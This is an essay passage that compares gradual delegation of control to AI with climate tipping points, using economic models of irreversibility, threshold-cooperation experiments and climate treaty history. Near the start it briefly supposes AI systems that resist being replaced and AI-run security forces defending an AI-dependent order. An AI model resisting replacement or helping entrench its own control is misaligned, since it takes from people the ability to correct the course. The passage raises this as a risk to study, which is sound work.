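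Rapid change can also do harm even when the level of delegation is safe. Abrams and colleagues associate thresholds in social systems with tipping caused by speed, where conditions change faster than a system can adapt. Kulveit and colleagues describe one form of adaptation, in which societies develop "cultural antibodies". People learned slowly, with some harm along the way, to recognise mass spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They might learn to deal with convincing fake videos and artificial companions too, if these arrived over thirty years. If new forms arrived every few months, people would still be learning about one when the next appeared. For delegation, as for the Atlantic circulation in some models, limiting the total might not be enough without also limiting the rate.

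Another difference is that nobody profits enough from the loss of an ice sheet to fight against restoring it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, their suppliers and everyone whose job depends on them, which would defend the new order with money and votes. Oil companies and oil-producing regions have defended the carbon economy in the same way. A society that depends on AI might have defenders that the carbon economy lacks, including security forces made up of obedient machines and, possibly, AI systems that resist being replaced.

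AI that has replaced teachers and engineers might also help reverse the change by helping people learn those skills again, as the version that gave students hints without answers suggests, whereas a melted ice sheet does not help the ice regrow. Whether people used AI this way would depend on whether anyone still wanted them to learn.

Losing control of AI could also leave a society less able to respond to every other problem, including climate change, epidemics and unjust laws. If the Amazon rainforest died back, governments would be poorer and busier, but they could still vote, investigate and change course. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could damage these methods of correction, and that it might cause harms that people would not recognise. AI systems might correct many errors, such as a badly designed vaccination programme, faster than people do. But people would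 have lost their say in what counted as an error, and if the AI systems got that wrong, nobody else could put it right.

The table compares delegation to AI with an ice sheet, and notes where the carbon-dependent economy is a closer match.

| Feature | Ice sheet | Delegation to AI | Are they alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How pressure builds | Many emissions, each minor | Many handovers, most of them minor | Yes, although emissions remain in the air while a firm can end a handover |
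| Self-reinforcing feedback | A lower surface is warmer and melts faster | Lost skill, competition and dependence lead to more delegation | Yes in form, but nobody has measured its strength for AI |
| Brakes | Physical processes such as snowfall | Strikes, laws and refusal, which may weaken as AI spreads | Partly, since only people can react to forecasts |
| Threshold | Uncertain, within an estimated range | Definable for some parts, unknown for society as a whole | Partly |
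| If the forcing falls | The ice may not return | Skills can return with practice | Less than they seem |
| Ability to cut the forcing | Depends on the carbon economy, not on the ice | May shrink as delegation grows | No, the carbon-dependent economy is closer |
| When will is not enough | Always, at present | When AI systems resist or are out of reach | Only in those cases |
| Evidence | Physics, past climates and satellites | Arguments, simple models, small studies and companies' own figures | No |
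| Speed | Centuries to millennia | Months to decades | No |
| Defenders of the new state | None | People who profit from it, and possibly AI systems | No, the carbon-dependent economy is closer |
| Effect on other problems | Makes them more expensive to solve | May remove people's ability to solve them | No |

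## Deciding when the threshold's position is unknown

Even if all the premises about delegation were true, people would still have to decide how much benefit to give up now to stay away from a threshold that nobody can locate. Economists have worked on choices like this since the 1970s, first for wilderness and later for the climate, and some have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

### What waiting is worth

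Suppose a government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam would bring a benefit of 10 in its early years. Its later value depends on whether a plant that grows only in the valley contains a useful medicine. There is a 60% chance that it does not, in which case the dam brings another 50, and a 40% chance that it does, in which case the dam causes a net loss of 40. Botanists will settle the question during the early years, whether or not the government builds the dam.

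| Choice | Early years | Later, if the plant is useless (60%) | Later, if it is useful (40%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 50 | −40 | 24 |
| Wait, then build only if the plant is useless | 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing and build anyway | 0 | 50 | −40 | 14 |
| Build now, if people could undo the dam for free | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Building the dam now is worth 24 on average, but waiting is worth 30 because the government can then avoid the bad outcome. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced this idea into environmental economics. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 16, the difference between waiting with the botanists' answer and waiting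 without it. Waiting is better as long as the early benefit is below 16.

The argument only compares averages, so it does not require anyone to be averse to risk. It does require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the botanists would never find out, waiting would only lose the early benefit, and if people could undo the dam for free, the government should build at once.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. If the building work were the only way to learn what the plant contains, waiting would be worth 14 and building 24. Extra caution is also not always right when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for caution holds more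 widely than economists had recognised, but it fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Restraint also sinks costs

The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy also has irreversible costs, which are a reason to wait even when the risk of lasting damage is a reason to act early. For example, a power company that installs scrubbers to clean the exhaust from burning coal cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

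Suppose scrubbers cost 40 and the pollution is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If the company waits for evidence, it pays 40 half the time, or 20 on average. But if the pollution is harmful, it will kill a lake during the wait. If the lake is worth 20, waiting costs 0.5 × (40 + 20) = 30 on average, which is less than the 40 for installing scrubbers now. If the lake is worth 60, waiting costs 50 on average, and the company should install the scrubbers now.

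Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one, and that political inflexibility adds to it because governments find it hard to abandon a policy once they have adopted it. According to Sims and Finnoff (2014) in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, when both irreversibilities are present, an environmental threshold and an economic threshold guide policy.

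Limits on AI also cause losses that cannot be recovered. A hospital that delays a useful diagnostic system cannot go back and treat the patients whose tumours it missed. But a government can lift most limits on AI more easily than a company can recover money it has spent on scrubbers. The main loss is the benefit people forgo during the delay, like the 10 from the dam's early years, and it grows as the delay gets longer.

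### Learning by moving closer

In the dam example the government learns by waiting, but some of the information about a climate threshold comes from warming itself. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who does not know where a tipping point lies and learns about its position by observing how the climate responds in each period.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the next ten steps of 0.1 °C. The first step has a 10% chance of crossing it. If nothing tips in the first five steps, the threshold must lie in one of the remaining five, so the sixth step has a 20% chance. Each safe step shows that the temperatures already reached are safe, but it also raises the chance that the next step will cross the threshold.

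This is still true if there may be no threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one exists somewhere in the ten steps, which puts the risk of the first step at 2%. After five safe steps, the chance that a threshold lies ahead has fallen to about 11%, but the risk of the next step has risen slightly, to 2.2%, because the remaining chance is spread over half as many steps. People can reasonably become more confident that there is no threshold, but they have no reason to treat the next step as safer.

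In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, and the effect grows over time. Peak warming is as much as 0.5 °C lower than it would be if the policymaker ignored tipping. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), put the increase in the near-term tax at up to 45%. The size of the effect depends on what tipping changes, which in the 2014 model is either the carbon cycle or the climate's sensitivity to emissions. Their later work also includes several tipping points that interact, because extra warming from one makes the others more likely.

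This kind of learning works only if the system responds soon after it crosses the threshold. An ice sheet may for centuries show little sign that it has crossed, so a step that looked safe may not have been. The loss of skills can also be delayed, because some disappear only when the last experienced staff retire.

### When extreme outcomes dominate

All these calculations multiply outcomes by their probabilities and add up the results. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that for climate change the sum might have no limit. Suppose an extra euro becomes four times as valuable to people each time their income halves. If each further halving is an eighth as likely as the last, it adds half as much to the expected value of an extra euro, and the total stays finite. But if each further halving is a third as likely, it adds four thirds as much, and the total grows for ever. Statisticians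 say a distribution like this has a fat tail.

People have little evidence about how strongly the climate responds to very high levels of greenhouse gas, and Weitzman thought this might mean that analysts cannot treat extreme outcomes as negligible. Taken literally, a cost–benefit analysis that includes those outcomes would require people to give up almost everything today to protect themselves against the worst case. Weitzman did not recommend this. He concluded that the results of such an analysis can depend mainly on how the analyst treats outcomes that nobody has observed.

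William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the sum is unlimited only if the probabilities of worse outcomes fall slowly enough and the value of an extra euro rises without limit as income approaches zero. People do not act as if both were true, or they would spend nearly all their income to remove the tiniest chance of an asteroid destroying civilisation. Nordhaus also argued that catastrophic warming would require policy to keep failing, since people can cut emissions faster if the danger turns out greater than they thought.

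The first part of this reply is a good objection to anyone who would forbid a technology, AI included, because of any imaginable catastrophe, however unlikely. The second part is weaker for AI, because it relies on people correcting their course, and they could not do that after losing control of it.

### Why groups fail when the threshold is uncertain

The discussion so far has assumed a single policymaker. In practice, many countries or companies have to act together, and uncertainty about a threshold can stop them from doing so. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten.

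Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each for a common pool. The cheap chips stood for cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The players first announced nonbinding targets and pledges, then made their contributions.

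If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and the other nine players have each put in 15, the tenth can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6 to put in 15 chips as well. Nobody needs to punish a player who holds back, because holding back already loses that player more than it saves. In an earlier theoretical paper, Barrett described this as nature enforcing the agreement.

Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160 chips. One more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75 to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back, so the player gains by keeping the money, even though the lower risk is worth €7.50 to the whole group. The player's benefit and cost are equal when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide, so cooperation should succeed when the range is narrower and collapse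 when it is wider.

| Position of the threshold | Value to one player of one more chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
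| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The average threshold and the loss were the same in every version, and only the width of the range changed. When the range was wide, the students still contributed more than self-interest predicts, mostly by buying the cheap chips. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) had already found that uncertainty about the size of the loss does little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the position of the threshold does a great deal.

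A game with a single round leaves no time for better information to arrive. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 players into groups of six and gave each player $40 for a ten-round game. Players could pay up to $4 per round into a common account, and would lose 90% of their remaining money if the account fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

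Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average, and groups that stayed uncertain contributed $101. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no reliable difference, but one that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the average to $124. If the true threshold had been $120, 70% of the groups with the narrower warning would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of those without a warning. There were only ten groups of each kind, so this difference could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning reached $132, the amount ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

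People play these games for small sums on a university campus, whereas governments can negotiate for years, threaten one another and sign treaties. Even so, the arithmetic of one more chip applies to any group whose members each bear the full burden of restraint and receive a small part of the benefit. That is discouraging for AI, where nobody has even a range for the threshold. The players also knew that a threshold existed and how much they would lose by crossing it. If they had thought there was only an even chance that the loss was real, one more chip would have been worth €0.75 even in the 145 to 155 version, and cooperation should have failed there too. Companies and governments that disagree about whether gradual loss of control is possible are in a worse position than these players. Hurlstone and colleagues report that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than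 when they face none, so a credible but vague warning is better than no warning.

### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the logic of the dam to AI. In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day cause a disaster, in which harmful uses of it emerge, and each sector using it at that point has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

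While no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. If μ is the probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, then

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss if it gets stuck), where η is the chance of getting stuck. In the example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half, so a sector that switches at the start has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in the first year. The damage after a disaster is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. The two technologies start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2% a year. The table shows the formula's results if the new one improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

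| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Best share of sectors using AI, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Best share, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption of AI should start slowly and speed up later. From about year 30, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly than one that improves gradually. More capable AI does more damage if it goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing in sectors that cannot stop using it. Faster improvement also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. If the damage is small enough that AI remains worth using after a disaster, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. Firms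 left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of AI, or a rule that keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

In their model, the rate at which disaster arrives does not depend on how many sectors use AI, so slower adoption leaves fewer sectors exposed but does not make disaster less likely. In a gradual loss of control, delegation would itself bring the threshold closer, which would strengthen the case for caution. However, the model's assumption also means that people learn about the danger just as quickly when they use almost no AI, which makes waiting look better than it may be.

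Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes that assumption. He contrasts "lab learning", which comes with time alone, with learning by doing, where people discover harm only by using AI, and sooner the more widely they use it. His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI causes damage of 3, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. For lab learning, suppose also that a laboratory has an even chance of detecting the harm during the first period. The table shows how much AI people should then use in the first period.

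| How people learn | Chance that AI is harmful | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By using AI | 30% | 100% | 59% |
| By using AI | 35% | 100% | 46% |
| With time alone | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| With time alone | 35% | 0% | 0% |

At 35%, AI does slightly more harm than good on average, so people should not use it if they have no chance to learn. If they learn by using it and can go back, they should adopt it everywhere at once, because the knowledge is worth one bad period. If they cannot go back, each extra use helps reveal the harm but also adds to the harm they are stuck with, so the best choice is to adopt it only partially.

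Acemoglu and Lensman assume that adoption is partly irreversible, with a fixed chance of getting stuck. Gans works out the fully reversible and fully irreversible cases separately. They disagree mainly about learning, and the best policy depends on whether knowledge comes with time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, or from use, as Gans assumes. In the last column, where nobody can undo adoption, people should use no AI at first if knowledge comes with time, and about half of what they could if it comes from use. Irreversibility still matters on Gans's assumptions, because in this example it removes the case for adopting AI everywhere at once.

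People probably learn in both ways. Drug regulators test medicines before releasing them, and similar tests can find many faults in an AI system. But Gans argues that laboratory tests can show only a technology's direct effects, not how a whole society adapts to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave. He also recommends funding alternative AI designs, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful.

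Learning from use can be slow, however. An article by Gans in Business and Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Leaded petrol poisoned people and Freon damaged the ozone layer, but governments banned them only after very wide use. Both models also treat a lack of observed harm as evidence of safety, which is justified only if harm would appear in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that relying on AI will destroy an essential skill. If a few years of use would certainly reveal the problem, seeing no sign of it in that time would reduce the chance to zero. If those years would reveal it only one time in ten, the chance would still be about 18%. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI hides the loss of skill for longer, so use could be least informative when the danger is greatest.

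A compromise is to use AI on a small scale first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release a system immediately or first test it in a sandbox, a limited trial, and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the dam example, suppose building a tenth of the dam would reveal whether the plant is useful. The early benefit would be 1, and if the plant proved useful, the government would be stuck with a loss of only 4. The average total would be 29.4, almost as good as waiting for the botanists.

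Small trials are much better at finding direct harms than at finding a threshold for a whole society. If one hospital relies on AI for ten years and its doctors lose their skill at reading scans, it can hire doctors from other hospitals, so dependence will look easy to reverse. If every hospital does the same, there will be no skilled doctors left to hire. A nationwide trial would come closer to revealing this, but if the loss proved lasting, the country would have to recruit or train doctors abroad, which would be possible only if doctors in other countries had kept the skill.

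## How climate governance has dealt with thresholds

Since negotiating the first climate treaty in 1992, governments have been deciding how close to go to climate thresholds without knowing where those thresholds lie. To deal with them adequately, governments needed to name the danger, set a limit with a margin for error, and accept binding duties that would keep the world within that limit. They also needed to monitor how close the world was to the limit and have a plan in case it was exceeded. These are separate tests, because a treaty can describe a danger well and still require little action.

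### A danger without a number

Nearly every country has joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 2 sets the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system", but does not specify that level. It adds that countries should reach the level within a time that lets ecosystems adapt naturally. The danger therefore depends partly on the speed of change, as it does for systems that tip when conditions change too fast.

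Under Article 3.3 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing precautions where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one excuse for delay, but it does not specify how much a government should do. Measures should also be cost-effective under the same sentence, so a government that does very little can claim to be following it.

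Both articles apply to thresholds without mentioning them. Article 2 has a gap, though, because stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations prevents the danger only if the chosen level is low enough. An ice sheet past its threshold would keep shrinking even if concentrations stopped rising. The climate scientist James Hansen argued in a 2005 lecture that tipping points were central to deciding what counts as dangerous interference.

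Governments therefore named the danger early, but they have not achieved the aim they attached to it. National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026) reports that carbon dioxide rose from 356.42 parts per million in 1992 to 426.8 in 2025. The rise in the latest year was 2.8 parts per million, above the ten-year average of 2.62.

### How the limit became 2 °C and then 1.5 °C

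The 2 °C figure predates the Convention. In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He was looking for a reasonable starting point and had not estimated any particular threshold.

In 1990 a group convened by the Stockholm Environment Institute came closer to the idea of a threshold. It proposed limits of 1 °C and 2 °C of warming. Above 1 °C, it warned, the climate might respond in rapid and unpredictable ways that could cause widespread damage to ecosystems, and above 2 °C the risk of grave damage would rise quickly. It also proposed that warming should not exceed 0.1 °C per decade. Governments later adopted the 2 °C limit but not the limit on the rate of warming.

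In 1995, the German government's advisory council on global change calculated a limit for the global average temperature. It started from the warmest period of recent geological history, which averaged about 16.1 °C, and added half a degree because it judged that people could tolerate slightly more warmth than had occurred naturally. This gave a limit of 16.6 °C, or about 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. Unlike an engineer's safety margin, which sets a bridge's permitted load below the load that might break it, the added half degree placed the limit above the range that the climate was known to have tolerated.

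European Union ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit on warming in 1996. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 took note of it, and the Cancún conference of 2010 adopted it formally. By then the small island states were pressing for 1.5 °C, because rising seas threatened to flood them even below 2 °C, and governments agreed to review the limit. The experts who took part in that review reported in 2015 that 2 °C should be seen as a line to defend, with less warming always preferable, rather than as a guardrail with safety on one side.

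The Paris Agreement, which governments reached later that year, combined the two numbers. Countries aim to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. In 2018 the IPCC compared the projected effects of the two limits. Warm-water reefs would decline by 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. The Arctic would have an ice-free summer about once a century at 1.5 °C and at least once a decade at 2 °C. The seas would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C. The IPCC added that the Greenland ice sheet, or marine ice in Antarctica, might become unstable at around 1.5 to 2 °C. Most of this argument concerns damage that grows steadily rather than thresholds.

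Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. They think concern about abrupt change arguably helped bring about the temperature limits, but that governments chose them mainly because of evidence of economic harm and because those limits mattered to vulnerable people.

The 1.5 °C limit is half a degree stricter than the one governments first agreed. It leaves a margin below most estimates of the warming at which the Atlantic circulation might collapse, but none for reefs and the ice sheets, whose estimated threshold ranges begin at or below 1.5 °C.

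### Binding procedures and voluntary amounts

The Convention asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, in wording too loose to be binding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 instead gave industrialised countries binding targets that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target by a wide margin, and developing countries, including China, had no targets.

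The Paris Agreement kept the duties that nearly every government would accept. Each country must submit a national plan every five years. The country decides what the plan contains, but each plan should go further than the last. A committee checks compliance, but it must be non-punitive, so a government that misses its own target faces embarrassment at most. A country can also leave on a year's notice. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

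The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these plans with the limit every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The October 2026 edition examines the pathway with the smallest overshoot of 1.5 °C that is still possible. On that pathway, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions have to fall 18% below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If every country kept its promises, emissions would fall 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035.

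UNEP projects warming of 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their pledges and continue with similar effort, and 2.1 °C if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the worse outlook since 2025 partly to the American withdrawal. The gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve has narrowed, but Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this is largely because the withdrawal led UNEP to stop counting the American promise.

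The cooperation experiments would lead one to expect plans that each country writes for itself, since players who gained little from their own restraint cooperated less when the threshold was uncertain. The plans have still been of some use. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to separate the effect of the Paris Agreement from that of cheaper technology.

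In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, narrowed the freedom governments thought they had. In an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the judges unanimously treated 1.5 °C as the primary temperature goal that countries had agreed. They held that each country's climate plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to that goal. They also found that all states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a state that leaves a treaty still has some obligations.

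A state that breaks these duties may have to end the breach and repair the damage. In international law, repair usually means restoring the earlier condition, or paying compensation where that is impossible. For a lost ice sheet or an extinct coral species, only compensation would be possible. The opinion does not bind governments, but national courts can rely on it.

Climate governance therefore gives states a binding duty to follow a procedure, but not to meet specific amounts. The Court's opinion is the strongest attempt so far to connect the procedure to amounts, but it has no means of enforcement.

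### What the IPCC could count

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 to assess how near the danger was. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC thought "large-scale discontinuities" in the climate were likely only above about 5 °C of warming. In its sixth assessment, completed in 2023, it judged that the risk from such events becomes high somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 °C. The estimated danger zone thus fell by several degrees in about twenty years, compared with half a degree for the official limit on warming.

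The IPCC's most influential tool, the carbon budget, has no threshold in it. Climate models and observations show that warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, at about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. This makes it possible to calculate how much more people can emit:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − further warming from other gases) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 billion tonnes

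The world has warmed by roughly 1.4 °C. If carbon dioxide were the only cause of warming, about 220 billion more tonnes could be emitted before warming reached 1.5 °C. But other gases also cause warming, and 1.4 °C is a rounded figure. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*, UNEP puts the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C at about 130 billion tonnes, or roughly three years of emissions at the current rate. The budget would last about twice as long if emissions fell in a straight line to zero. That fits the only pathway within the budget that UNEP found, in which emissions reach zero by 2031, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5°C warming target, UN declares*.

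The carbon budget is useful because each tonne counts the same, whoever emits it and whenever they do, but this also makes it a poor guide to thresholds. The "even chance" refers to keeping warming within 1.5 °C and does not cover the risk that an ice sheet tips at 1.4 °C. In 2018 the IPCC warned that thawing permafrost and wetlands could reduce the budget by up to 100 billion tonnes over this century, but it left them out of its main figure of 580 billion. In 2021 it included an estimate of these feedbacks. Subtracting tonnes in this way works for gradual feedbacks but cannot account for a sudden dieback of the Amazon.

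In its sixth assessment, the IPCC used "low-likelihood, high-impact" storylines to describe how bad outcomes might unfold when it could not estimate their probability. In one, sea level rises by close to two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Kopp and colleagues object to the label because the IPCC used it both for outcomes it knew were improbable and for outcomes whose probability nobody knows. They would call the second kind "unknown-likelihood, high-impact". A planner who reads "low likelihood" might reasonably ignore an outcome that nobody has shown to be unlikely.

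The IPCC's seventh assessment gives the subject more space. Governments approved its outline in 2025, and the physical science volume has one chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points and another on how the Earth would respond to overshoot. Levitan (2026), in *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C*, reports that the main volumes should appear by 2029 and will also assess solar radiation modification (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). But governments have not agreed on a publication date. Lebanon 24's *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية* reports concern that the assessment could come too late for the 2028 global stocktake, the five-yearly review of countries' collective progress toward the Paris goals.

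The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reports that the first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average. The European Union's Copernicus service estimates a more than 99% chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5 °C, according to 潘 (2026) in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. It would be the second calendar year to do so, after 2024. Part of the excess comes from El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so.

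The Paris Agreement does not define how to measure its 1.5 °C limit, but people usually take it to mean an average over decades, so a single hot year does not breach it. With a 20-year average centred on the year in question, scientists could confirm a crossing only about ten years after it happened, unless they used forecasts for the remaining years. Climate Centre notes that the WMO sees a 75% chance that the 2026–2030 average will exceed 1.5 °C.

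Monitoring works well for temperatures and emissions, but there is hardly any system for monitoring thresholds. Satellites measure the mass of the ice sheets, and instruments across the Atlantic measure the ocean's circulation. However, no institution is responsible for telling governments that a part of the climate has tipped, and no government has agreed to do anything different if it has.

### Planning to pass the limit and return

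In September 2026 UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, which accepts that the world will pass 1.5 °C within a few years and describes a path of "overshoot, peak and decline". UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, keeps 1.5 °C as the goal but says the world must now approach it from above. In the best case in the October report, subtitled *The Point of Return*, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century, with a 66% chance of staying within that peak. It then has about an even chance of being back at 1.5 °C or below by 2100.

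The return requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. The world emits that much in eight years. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as emitting it warms it, this would lower temperatures by about 0.14 °C. The fall from the peak is 0.2 to 0.3 °C, so the rest would have to come mainly from lower emissions of other gases such as methane, whose warming fades within decades. UNEP is not sure that this much removal is achievable. Delay makes the return harder, since every five years of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.1 °C to the peak.

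The height and length of an overshoot matter more for thresholds than whether one occurs. If warming passes 1.5 °C around 2030 and returns by 2100, the overshoot lasts about 70 years. In simulations by Bochow and colleagues, the Greenland ice sheet survived if warming was back at 1.5 °C by 2200, so this pathway would probably protect it if those models are right. It would do very little for coral reefs, because they respond within about a decade and their threshold is now estimated at 1.2 °C. A plan based on thresholds would set different return dates for different parts of the climate, but UNEP's headline gives only one.

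The plan's critics point to different omissions. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes the September report for hardly mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out. Levitan points out that it avoids solar radiation modification, the one method that might lower temperatures quickly. UNEP itself describes the pathway as the best remaining option, but calls it "by no means an acceptable or preferred" one in a passage quoted in Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*.

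Scientists proposed these plans, and governments have agreed to very little of them. The countries in the Convention hold a conference, or COP, every year. The main decision of COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, referred to limiting the size and duration of any overshoot but assigned no country a share of the work.

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, went backwards. The draft of its main decision acknowledged that temperatures would exceed 1.5 °C and that countries needed to limit the size and duration of the overshoot. The draft also reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal and warned that the carbon budget was shrinking fast, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. But countries did not adopt the draft, so it has no standing (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

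Countries also disagreed over how to respond to overshoot, mainly because of fossil fuels. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft because it did not mention fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* names Russia and a group of Arab states led by Saudi Arabia as the main opponents of any such mention. Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. On either account, a few dozen governments could block the rest because the conferences decide by consensus. Countries also postponed work on guidance for national plans and on how the conferences make decisions.

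There is a pathway for bringing warming back down, but no agreement on who would remove the carbon dioxide, who would pay, or what would happen if warming went past 1.8 °C.

### The quarrel over tipping points

Researchers who work on thresholds disagree about whether climate policy should centre on them. Timothy Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber argued in 2007 that governments should exclude any strategy that clearly fails to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. They also wanted policy to tip the economy towards low-carbon energy in time to prevent tipping points in the climate.

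Lenton and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points — too risky to bet against*, turned the case into a formula:

emergency = *p* × *D* × *τ*/*T*

Here *p* is the probability of the bad outcome and *D* the damage it would do. The time people need to react is *τ*, and *T* is the time left in which a reaction can still prevent the outcome. If reaching net-zero emissions takes 30 years and an ice sheet will tip unless emissions stop within 20, *τ*/*T* is 1.5. They write that people have lost control of whether tipping happens once the ratio is above one, and they thought this might already be the case. Russell describes the same comparison for AI.

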